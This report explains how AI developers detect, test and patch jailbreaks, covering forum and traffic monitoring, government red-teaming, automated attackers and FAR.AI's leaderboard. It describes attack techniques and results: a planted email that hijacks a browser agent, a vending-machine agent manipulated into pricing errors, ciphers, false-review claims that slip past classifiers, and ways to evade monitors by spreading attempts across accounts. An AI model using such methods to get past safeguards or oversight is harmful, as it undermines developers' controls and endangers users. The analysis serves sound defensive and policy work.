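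After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards. It did not promise to tell other developers. Officials who learn of a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model could pass it on, but the arrangement as Anthropic describes it does not require them to.

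## Watching social media, forums and user traffic for exploits

Bug bounties and disclosure rules help only if the person who finds a jailbreak is willing to tell the developer. Some people instead post it, sell it or quietly keep using it, so developers also search for jailbreaks themselves. Developers use "monitoring" for two practices. In public monitoring, staff or contractors watch the places where people share exploits, such as X, Reddit, Discord, the code-sharing site GitHub and criminal markets. In traffic analysis, the developer searches its own stored conversations for signs that someone has got past the safeguards.

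Monitoring social media and forums can reveal a technique before anyone has used it on the developer's model, such as one that people are using against a competitor. But a post doesn't establish whether the technique works, how many people have tried it or what they wanted from it. The developer can often find this out from the requests and responses in its own traffic. Traffic analysis misses whatever people do with other companies' models or on their own computers, and any technique that nobody has tried yet.

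It also misses conversations that the developer doesn't keep. Some business customers use models under zero data retention, which normally means that the provider does not store their requests and answers. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, lists an OpenAI announcement of 19 August 2026 about offering this for its frontier models. Live classifiers can still check these conversations as they happen, but if a new jailbreak appears on a forum a week later, the developer can't search them for earlier uses of it.

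### What developers say they watch

The fullest account of this kind of monitoring is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic hires threat-intelligence vendors, companies that gather signs of attack from outside sources, to look for universal jailbreaks concerning CBRN weapons, black markets in jailbreaks, and leaked API keys. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model. Anthropic lets some vetted organisations use its models without the classifiers blocking answers, so someone who stole one of their keys could avoid the classifiers without a jailbreak.

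Anthropic also uses the vendors to check whether its bounty pays enough. If universal jailbreaks sold for more on the black market than the company offered, finders would have a reason to sell them there, and Anthropic says it might then raise its rewards. If the company learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case that the safeguards are sufficient, a designated executive must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

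People also use Anthropic's models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says its monitoring of stored traffic covers all of these platforms, with some technical differences that it does not explain.

Google (2026) describes a similar combination. After a launch, it uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse of its consumer products, analyses its logs, and follows "third-party signals via social media and trusted partners". It does not define these signals, which could range from jailbreak prompts to complaints about wrong answers.

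In 2026, OpenAI promised to keep testing GPT-5.6 during deployment, with automated attacks running continuously. Its investigators also combine ChatGPT traffic with evidence from other platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of investment scammers who often targeted American men in their forties with medical careers by replying to their social media posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging. Writing a friendly message about golf requires no jailbreak, so watching forums for exploits would not have uncovered this network.

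These accounts show that the companies monitor for exploits, but not how well. Anthropic's 2025 report, for example, doesn't give the number of jailbreaks its vendors found or how long each had been public when they found it.

### From a forum post to a repair

On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a Russian-speaking user of a dark web forum claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and found weaknesses in it that could be used to bypass restrictions on information security. The user posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. ZeroFox, a company that sells threat intelligence, described the post in its *Flash Report* (2026).

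A developer that learned of this post would have to take several steps before anyone could fix the model. Developers have documented only some of these steps for jailbreaks found in public.

| Step | What happens to the post | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A vendor or employee copies the post and the file | Documented: Anthropic pays vendors to watch forums and black markets |
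| Removal of duplicates | Staff compare the technique with those they already know | Inferred: researchers have published ways to do it |
| Test | Staff run the technique against the live system | Inferred for public posts, though OpenAI reproduces attacks that its hired testers report |
| Rating | Staff judge how serious it is | Documented: Anthropic ranks the jailbreaks it discovers by severity |
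| Handover | Engineers get examples with which to improve the classifiers | Documented: Anthropic, in general terms |

ZeroFox collects its material from open sources, social media, its own data and covert contact with criminals. Most public posts can be collected without covert contact. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built programs that searched public sites every hour for 127 terms related to vulnerabilities. A language model then judged which of the matching posts were relevant.

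Gasmi and colleagues removed duplicates before testing, which saves work because the same jailbreak often appears on several sites. Their software merged prompts whose meanings had a similarity score above 0.85, cutting 312 usable files to 198 distinct prompts. This is sensible for counting techniques but risky for fixing the weaknesses they exploit. The 2023 study of shared prompts found that changing a few words can make a weak prompt much stronger, and the software would probably merge the two versions. A developer should group the variants but still test each one.

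To test a jailbreak, staff have to check whether it works for requests other than the one in the post. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their program separates the jailbreaking part of a prompt from the harmful request, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. The developer also has to run the test on its own system, with the classifiers on. Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and found that only 16.9% of these methods had meaningful success on more than one family of models. A post about a competitor's chatbot is therefore a reason to run a test, but weak evidence that the jailbreak will work on the developer's own system.

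After the test, Anthropic chooses a response based on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it preserves the model's abilities, how many subjects it covers, what each possible fix would cost, and how much that fix would inconvenience honest users.

### Loud claims

ZeroFox doesn't report testing the forum user's file, and warns that it cannot always verify its information independently. Extracting the system prompt proves little, since Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts. The claim about information security is more plausible, because Amazon's researchers got round some of the same restrictions that week. If Anthropic was right on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, the posted file gave at most narrow access.

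Sellers have even more reason to exaggerate. On 8 June a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gave no prices. A user of another criminal forum wrote that Telegram channels and bots were selling low-cost jailbreak prompts. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but this is weak evidence that none existed. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, after which a jailbreak for them would have been worthless to buyers, and ZeroFox stopped collecting on 16 June.

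If a developer runs a posted jailbreak and the model refuses, the jailbreak may still have worked for the person who posted it. The developer may have changed a classifier since then, or the technique may work only occasionally. The developer can check by searching stored traffic for the posted wording. If some accounts used it and received harmful answers, the technique worked. If many accounts tried it and none received harmful answers, the developer can reasonably set the report aside.

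The public rarely learns whether a developer has managed to reproduce a reported attack. After a company reported in 2025 that simple tricks, such as disguising the text of a request, worked on GPT-5, an OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that OpenAI was "continually improving safeguards". Readers could not tell from this whether OpenAI had reproduced the attack.

### What researchers find in public communities

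Most of what is known about shared jailbreaks still comes from 2023. The study by Shen and colleagues remains a standard reference, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) still cites an earlier count of 131 jailbreak communities on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms. Researchers could also use JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Users uploaded prompts, and others voted them up if they worked and down if they didn't, so a developer could read the front page to learn which jailbreaks people found most useful.

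The most direct successor is PrompTrend, in which Gasmi and colleagues monitored public English-language sources on Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and specialised security forums from January to May 2025. Of the 198 distinct prompts, 85 came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the forums. None came from X, where many people who refuse to sign secrecy agreements post their jailbreaks. The researchers don't explain the gap, but their method most likely missed the prompts posted there.

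They tested rewritten versions of the prompts on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models refused 53% of the attempts and gave harmful answers to 2%. Another 45% produced partial or ambiguous answers, so the 2% depends heavily on what the researchers counted as harmful. An attacker needs only one version that works, and at a 2% success rate, 71 versions of a prompt would produce an average of 1.4 harmful answers per model.

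Some of PrompTrend's numbers are inconsistent. PrompTrend reports success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk prompts, although the overall rate was 2% and there were no high-risk prompts. It also describes software that finds 2,800 distinct vulnerabilities in a daily stream of posts, but five months of collection produced only 352 candidates. The study is useful for its method and the rough mix of sources, but its rates deserve little weight.

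Gasmi and colleagues also rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for harm potential, sophistication and popularity in the community. The highest score was 47, so they concluded that severe threats are rare on public forums and that skilled attackers probably keep theirs private. They may be right, but rating prompts one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. FAR.AI built its universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 from public techniques, and a vendor who reports only posts that look severe on their own would miss the techniques used to build such jailbreaks.

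Jailbreaks have also become a smaller share of public discussion in at least one large community. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of the main Reddit forum about the chatbot, found that jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% of the forum's material in March 2023 to 0.4% by the end of the study period. The forum may have attracted more ordinary users, or the jailbreakers may have moved to Discord or lost interest. In any of these cases, a developer that kept watching the same forum would see fewer warnings without being any safer.

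Researchers know less about how long shared jailbreaks last. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest each prompt after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but published only a single snapshot. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, from 2026, comes closer to measuring duration, though for instructions planted on web pages. It took pages that contained prompt injections in October 2025 and checked archived copies from three, six and twelve months earlier for the same injections. When tested, the injections worked in only 5 of 800 trials on closed-source models and 50 of 1,200 on small ones. Exploits can thus stay online whether or not they work, so the number online is a poor measure of the danger.

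### Finding new jailbreaks in stored traffic

Traffic analysis covers far more material than monitoring social media and forums, and nearly all of it is harmless. Jailbreak attempts are hard to identify by general features such as length and variety of vocabulary. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real conversations with and without jailbreaks, and the two groups overlapped almost completely on most of these measures. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal conversations, but too many ordinary messages are long for length to be of much use in detecting them.

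Detectors trained on known jailbreaks go out of date. Piet and colleagues assembled a chronological set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained a detector every week on its own labels for new prompts, with no further human labelling. This cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with one harmless request in a thousand wrongly flagged.

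Self-training works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If an attack is unlike anything in the detector's training data, the detector labels it harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label. For such attacks, Piet and colleagues use active monitoring, the test that combines a suspected jailbreak with other harmful questions. It judges a prompt by its effect on the model, so it needs no earlier examples. It found some unfamiliar attacks that the self-trained detector missed, including the machine-generated gibberish of 2023. But it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, even at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, and the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, not to retrain classifiers automatically.

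Both methods would probably perform worse in practice than these results suggest. The researchers did not have a company's traffic, so they simulated it by sampling jailbreaks according to their votes on JailbreakChat and adding harmless requests from another collection. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector and would put the whole attack into one message. An attacker who spreads a request over a long conversation, or rewords it until it gets past the detector, would be much harder to catch.

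### Exploits that nobody posts

Public monitoring can't find a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret. Anthropic considered this case in 2025 and judged it unlikely to give anyone lasting help with a weapon. It argued that the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before any bounty hunter, red-teamer or person who posts jailbreaks for fun, because the company can respond once one of them reveals it. Someone who bought a secret jailbreak would need a seller who dealt only with buyers who kept quiet, and would risk detection when buying it.

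Watching public posts, like running a bounty, exposes an attacker's jailbreak only if somebody else finds the same one, which is unlikely if the model has many separate weaknesses. Bounty hunters also work on fixed questions within a fixed scope, while an attacker looks only for what their project needs. As people stop posting jailbreaks, it also becomes less likely that someone will reveal the attacker's by accident.

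If an attacker keeps an exploit private, stored traffic is the only evidence the developer has. An attacker who needs dozens of answers to make a biological weapon gives the monitors many chances to detect him. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful exchange, it would catch at least one of 30 exchanges 96% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a monitor that misses a technique once will probably keep missing it. Attackers can also spread their questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

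### Posts that spread faster than the repair

A working jailbreak on a popular forum can reach thousands of people before the developer finishes testing it. Jailbreakers sometimes post one on the day a model launches. Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It counts a jailbreak as public if people can easily find it by searching the internet for a word such as "jailbreak", so one shared only in a private Discord group doesn't count.

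That expectation limits how slowly the company can notice a post. Suppose it takes one day to notice a public jailbreak and five days to repair it, and only one is open at a time. For a jailbreak to be open no more than one day in ten, a new one could appear at most once every 60 days. For one day in five, the limit would be once every 30 days. Noticing a post a day sooner shortens the exposure as much as repairing it a day faster. If noticing took a week instead, new jailbreaks would have to appear half as often to stay within the same limits.

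Once the developer has the post, it can search its traffic for the same wording and close variants, count the accounts that used them, and suspend those that asked for something dangerous. It can also check when the technique was first used. If that was two months before the post, people were sharing the jailbreak privately, and the developer should examine more closely what those early accounts obtained. These steps can't retract answers that users have already received.

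### Harmless people under review

Traffic analysis exposes many harmless users to scrutiny. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that 228 people, about a quarter of the regular users in its sample, said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Many wanted to explore its limits, entertain themselves or get information it had refused to give. In a monitor's records, someone tricking a chatbot into swearing may look much like someone practising for a more harmful attack.

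When attacks are rare, even a good detector flags mostly harmless conversations. Suppose a million conversations include 100 dangerous jailbreaks. At the error rates Piet and colleagues report for active monitoring, a developer would find 96 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. The weekly retrained detector would find nearly all 100 and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten flags would still be false. Staff who read every flagged conversation would mostly be reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Only about half of the chatbot users in the survey said they kept sensitive data out of their chats or edited what they entered.

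A developer can reduce this intrusion by having a slower, more accurate model check each flag before any person sees the conversation. It can also wait for a pattern of flags, since someone who needs months of help with a weapon should trigger several on dangerous subjects, while a curious user may trigger one on a silly subject and stop. Waiting is much riskier for cyberattacks. It also requires the developer to keep everybody's conversations for longer, which conflicts with the privacy promises that business customers want.

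### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to meet those duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits signatories to monitor each model after release to check whether its risks are still acceptable and whether they must update the report they file on it with the EU's AI Office.

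The Code lists monitoring "software repositories, known malware, public forums, and/or social media for patterns of use" as one example of a suitable method. Other examples include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, user feedback, and logging requests and answers in ways that preserve privacy. Signatories must take these examples into account, but a company could sign the Code and not monitor Discord if its other methods were adequate. The list doesn't include criminal markets or threat-intelligence vendors, and it sets no deadline for noticing a public jailbreak.

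CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter as a whole goes far beyond current industry practice. However, the chapter's requirements for watching forums add little to what Anthropic and Google already say they do. Its requirements for outside testing are stronger. Signatories generally have to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

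The Code also bars signatories from delaying publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's biology bounty has no such deadline, and the limit may not cover bounty hunters, because the Code sets it for independent evaluators. A working biology jailbreak would probably fall under the exception anyway, at least until the company had fixed it.

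## Teams and automated tools that search for holes

Bounty hunters and forum users look for jailbreaks when it suits them. To avoid depending on them, a developer can assign people or programs to keep attacking its live system, with more access than any outsider has. The developer's own staff, a security firm or a government body may do this work.

Developers also commission tests before a release, but a single test only shows how one version of a system held up against one team. The result goes out of date as the developer changes its classifiers and attackers invent new techniques. In a dedicated search, the same people come back after each repair and try to get past it. They also come to know the system well, which helps them find flaws in how its parts fit together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards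 through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) both draw this lesson from the companies' work with CAISI, the US testing centre, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The collaborations are voluntary. According to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute's specialists in attacking AI models aim to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

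### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI and CAISI began looking for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on the user's behalf. OpenAI had given CAISI early access, so CAISI's team had some understanding of the design before it attacked the released version. The team found two new flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

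CAISI's team found two conventional software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, using the agent to help with the search. The team first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of the product's other protections. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack, which also got past OpenAI's AI-based protections, worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

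CAISI found the attack because its team knew both conventional software security and the weaknesses of agents. A reviewer looking only at the software flaws would have rated them nearly harmless, and a prompt injection specialist probably would not have looked for them. The case supports the rule in Anthropic's later draft severity scale that lets staff raise a rating for dangerous combinations.

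### More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biology safeguards

AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team, which included experts in biosecurity and in attacking models, looked for universal jailbreaks. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week.

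OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI, which led to three kinds of repair:

- Engineers changed the product itself. For example, AISI found faults in its configuration that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.
- OpenAI corrected the way its systems enforced its policies. It gives no example.
- It trained some of its classifiers further, and it tested and improved its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and with automated tools.

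Training a classifier further does not fix a jailbreak if the harmful text never reaches the classifier. The software mistake that let extra text through in Anthropic's 2024 bounty was similar. Testers who attack only the model, or only the classifier, will miss faults like these.

Both companies gave the government testers help that an attacker doesn't have.

| Kind of access | OpenAI to AISI | Anthropic to CAISI and AISI | An ordinary attacker |
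|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Versions of the model with safeguards removed | Yes, some removed | Yes, up to all of them | No |
| Detailed internal rules on what to block | Yes | Yes | Published rules only |
| View of how the safeguards judge an attack | The written reasoning of the monitoring model | Classifier scores | Usually only whether an answer arrives |
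| Protection from account bans | Yes, OpenAI switched off enforcement | Not stated | No |

This access speeds up AISI's search, so a criminal would need longer to find a jailbreak. OpenAI points out that some of the failures would be much harder for a malicious user to find. By the end of the period, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and it triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably allow it to detect real attackers while they were developing an attack, and eventually ban them.

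The inference is reasonable for someone who develops the whole attack on one account. But an attacker could spread his attempts over many accounts, or get a finished technique from someone else and set off far fewer flags. Practising on a less protected model would probably help him less. CAISI analysed a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan and found that attacks that beat more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

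### What the same testers found at Anthropic

Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers to attack, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. For example, early classifiers could miss harmful content entirely if the text falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. Ciphers and other disguises also got harmful requests through until Anthropic improved its detection.

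One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's standard detection missed. The company decided that blocking this technique was not enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. It does not say what it changed. Its later design, which checks each answer together with the request, would fit the description, but Anthropic doesn't link the two.

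Anthropic believes that public bounties bring in many different reports, while specialist teams find complex flaws that take deep technical knowledge to uncover. The later results for the two-stage classifier system are consistent with this, since expert testers outperformed bounty participants. However, in its account of the government testing, Anthropic does not give the number of jailbreaks found or estimate the hours spent, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers' work became harder as the classifiers improved.

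### Universal jailbreaks in newer models

Xander Davies's team at AISI has attacked the safeguards of most leading developers for two years. In a talk published as *State of Jailbreaks*, he reported that the team had broken every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), AISI's trends report of December 2025 also found that safeguards had improved, that no system withstood attack, and that companies differed widely.

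Davies credits the gains to engineering work on safeguards rather than to smarter models. Across the models he compared, scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² of 0.097). A developer therefore can't expect its next model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is smarter.

The testers also improved. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that, according to The Decoder, bypassed every safeguard on malicious cyber requests. In May it agreed to test safeguards with Microsoft.

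The most detailed results concern GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026 with what it called its most robust safeguards yet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing, with OpenAI improving the system in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber work in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve its abilities on public tests of offensive skill. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

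This is OpenAI's summary of AISI's work, but a company has little reason to exaggerate findings like these. The most useful number, how long AISI needed in each round, is missing. The rounds should have taken longer each time if OpenAI's repairs closed underlying gaps, and about the same time if the repairs only blocked the reported techniques. Even that test would be imperfect, because AISI's testers also learn from every round.

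Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Sol's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They too could see the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they worked. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but it says only that it has "worked to" mitigate AISI's jailbreaks.

### Programs that attack models

Human testers are scarce and slow, so developers have automated part of the search. One model proposes an attack, software runs it against the target, and a judge, often another model, scores the result. The first model uses the score to write its next attempt. Developers then train the defence on the successful attacks and repeat the process against the stronger version.

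OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click, type and read pages for the user. OpenAI trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The model could test a draft attack in a simulator, which returned a full record of the browser agent's likely reasoning and actions. It could then revise and retest the draft several times before choosing a final attack.

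In one example, the attacking model planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its hidden instructions and sent the user's boss a resignation letter. Some of the attack strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in reports from outsiders. OpenAI used the attacks it had discovered to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users in December 2025.

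OpenAI argues that its attacking model has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's private reasoning, which the company hides from users. It also has a great deal of computing power. These advantages help OpenAI find any given weakness first, but a defender has to find all the important weaknesses, while an attacker needs only one. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

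OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the company's next automated attacker, which trained alongside the models it attacked. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail, and the defending models earned one when they resisted the attack and also finished the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defending model could have scored perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

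OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13%. OpenAI did not say how much time or how many attempts each side had, which makes the comparison less convincing. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulated copy, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item costing more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel a customer's order.

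OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those that come from the user). At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 0.75%. Yet Gray Swan, using its own selection of prompt injections, put the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 27.0%. In OpenAI's test of known injections hidden in search results and function calls, Sol scored 0.910 out of 1, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1.

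These tests used different attacks, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a defence trained against one attacking model will do best against that model, even in new scenarios. The 0.05% is strong evidence of how well the training worked, but much weaker evidence of how Sol will do against other attackers. Tests by outsiders such as Gray Swan are better evidence for that.

OpenAI also uses automated searches to find universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, or about a month on a thousand of them. To measure how useful the best jailbreak was, OpenAI tested it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps.

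| Test of the best automated jailbreak on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the safeguards at the time | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, and the safeguards were almost entirely responsible for stopping it. The final 0% applies only to this attack. It would be more reassuring to know how a new search of the same size did against the repaired system. Judging by the published figures, AISI's experts did better in a few hours than this enormous search, since their jailbreaks got long cyber tasks past the safeguards. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't report AISI's results as CyberGym scores against the same version.

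The two approaches can complement each other. Government testers built an automated system that took one of their weaker jailbreaks of Anthropic's safeguards and refined it, step by step, into an effective universal one. Anthropic is using the result to improve its defences.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Company accounts of this work mostly compare a model with its predecessor, so buyers and governments can't learn from those comparisons how it compares with a competitor's model. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated search on several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts, including 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5.

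The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from academic papers, public code and online forums. They rewrote most of them, because developers tend to block the exact wording of prompts that circulate widely. Software then combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The attacks did not change in response to the target's answers.

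To score the attacks, the researchers used 360 harmful requests generated by language models, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions reviewed by outside experts, and the rest were plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. An automated judge counted an answer as a success if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. To save money, the researchers tried every attack on a small sample first and used the full set only for attacks that did well enough, to see which ones passed FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

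| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal. For an attacker who wanted only cyber help, the cost of finding a universal attack on Grok fell to about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary. The expert had not tailored his attacks to any particular model, so these counts probably understate what an expert could do against Grok.

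Against Grok and Gemini, random search and the expert did best in much the same fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use random search to find out cheaply where its safeguards are weakest, even if it needs experts to learn how badly they can fail.

Newer models were not always safer. The expert's attacks included 10 universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four fields. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that withstood the attacks, had no universal jailbreaks in the test either, although AISI had found one for GPT-5.5 that spring.

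### Why the leaderboard sets a floor

AISI's results on GPT-5.6 Sol are the clearest reason not to read $14,200 as the price of a jailbreak. FAR.AI found no jailbreak in the week of 13 July, while AISI had found one in every round of testing before the launch on 9 July. The results are compatible because AISI could see inside the safeguards, its testers could change an attack as they went along, and OpenAI had fixed what AISI reported by the time FAR.AI tested.

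Timm and colleagues left such adaptive attacks out because they cost too much to run against every model and request. They acknowledge that these attacks, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. They also tested only conversations, not agents working through long tasks. Their figures therefore set a lower limit on what attackers can do. The cost figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so an attacker starting from nothing would have to build or obtain something similar.

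The sample was also small. The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the researchers drew 1,000 of these at random. By the rule used earlier for bounties, no successes in 1,000 tries means, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. That could be anywhere from none to about 300,000 combinations.

The judge also missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes, according to the researchers' hand check of 600 answers. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% and never count as universal. Grok 4.3's 10 biology jailbreaks show that the misses were not spread evenly, and the judge presumably recognised the most detailed answers more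 reliably. Still, the judge's misses may partly explain why Grok 4.5 had none in biology.

The judge rarely accepts a failed attack, so FAR.AI's results are strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak. They are weaker evidence that Fable 5 and Sol were hard to jailbreak, because the judge more often errs by rejecting successful attacks. Still, the gap between the two pairs is far too large for judging errors to explain.

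FAR.AI has also worked with the two companies at the top, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with the companies to mitigate them. This gives FAR.AI some interest in showing that such work is effective. It may also have affected the result more directly, because the two companies could already have fixed weaknesses to the kinds of attack that FAR.AI favours. A tester who favours other attacks might find a smaller gap.

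### A minimum standard for safeguards

With the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get a model to give practical help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose this threshold because other developers already meet it with publicly described methods. They recommend independent checks on the request, the model's reasoning, its internal computations and its answer, so that an attack has to get past all of them. They also advise developers to test combinations of techniques, since a model may resist each one separately but not together.

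FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It would suit that purpose because a failure is easy to demonstrate and hard to excuse, but passing it would not be enough to justify releasing a very capable model. A developer could pass by training its classifiers on the 67 techniques and still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which the researchers have left for later versions. They accept that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, and they plan to update it as attacks and defences change.

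## Repairing a model once a hole is known

A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct, so a patch for an AI system is any change after release that stops a known attack from working or, in practice, makes it succeed much less often. To know what a patch achieved, a developer has to measure how often the reported attack succeeds, how often variations on it succeed, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block, both before and after the change. If only the reported attack succeeds less often, the developer has probably blocked one wording of an attack that still works in others.

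### What a developer can change

| Repair | Speed | What it stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase | Hours | Prompts that contain the phrase | Blocks honest users who quote it |
| Change instructions or settings | Hours to days | A whole route of attack, if a setting was at fault | May change the model's behaviour for everyone |
| Retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The reported technique and many variants | Blocks some harmless requests that resemble the attack |
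| Retrain the model | Often months | Possibly the underlying weakness | High cost, and changes in unrelated behaviour |
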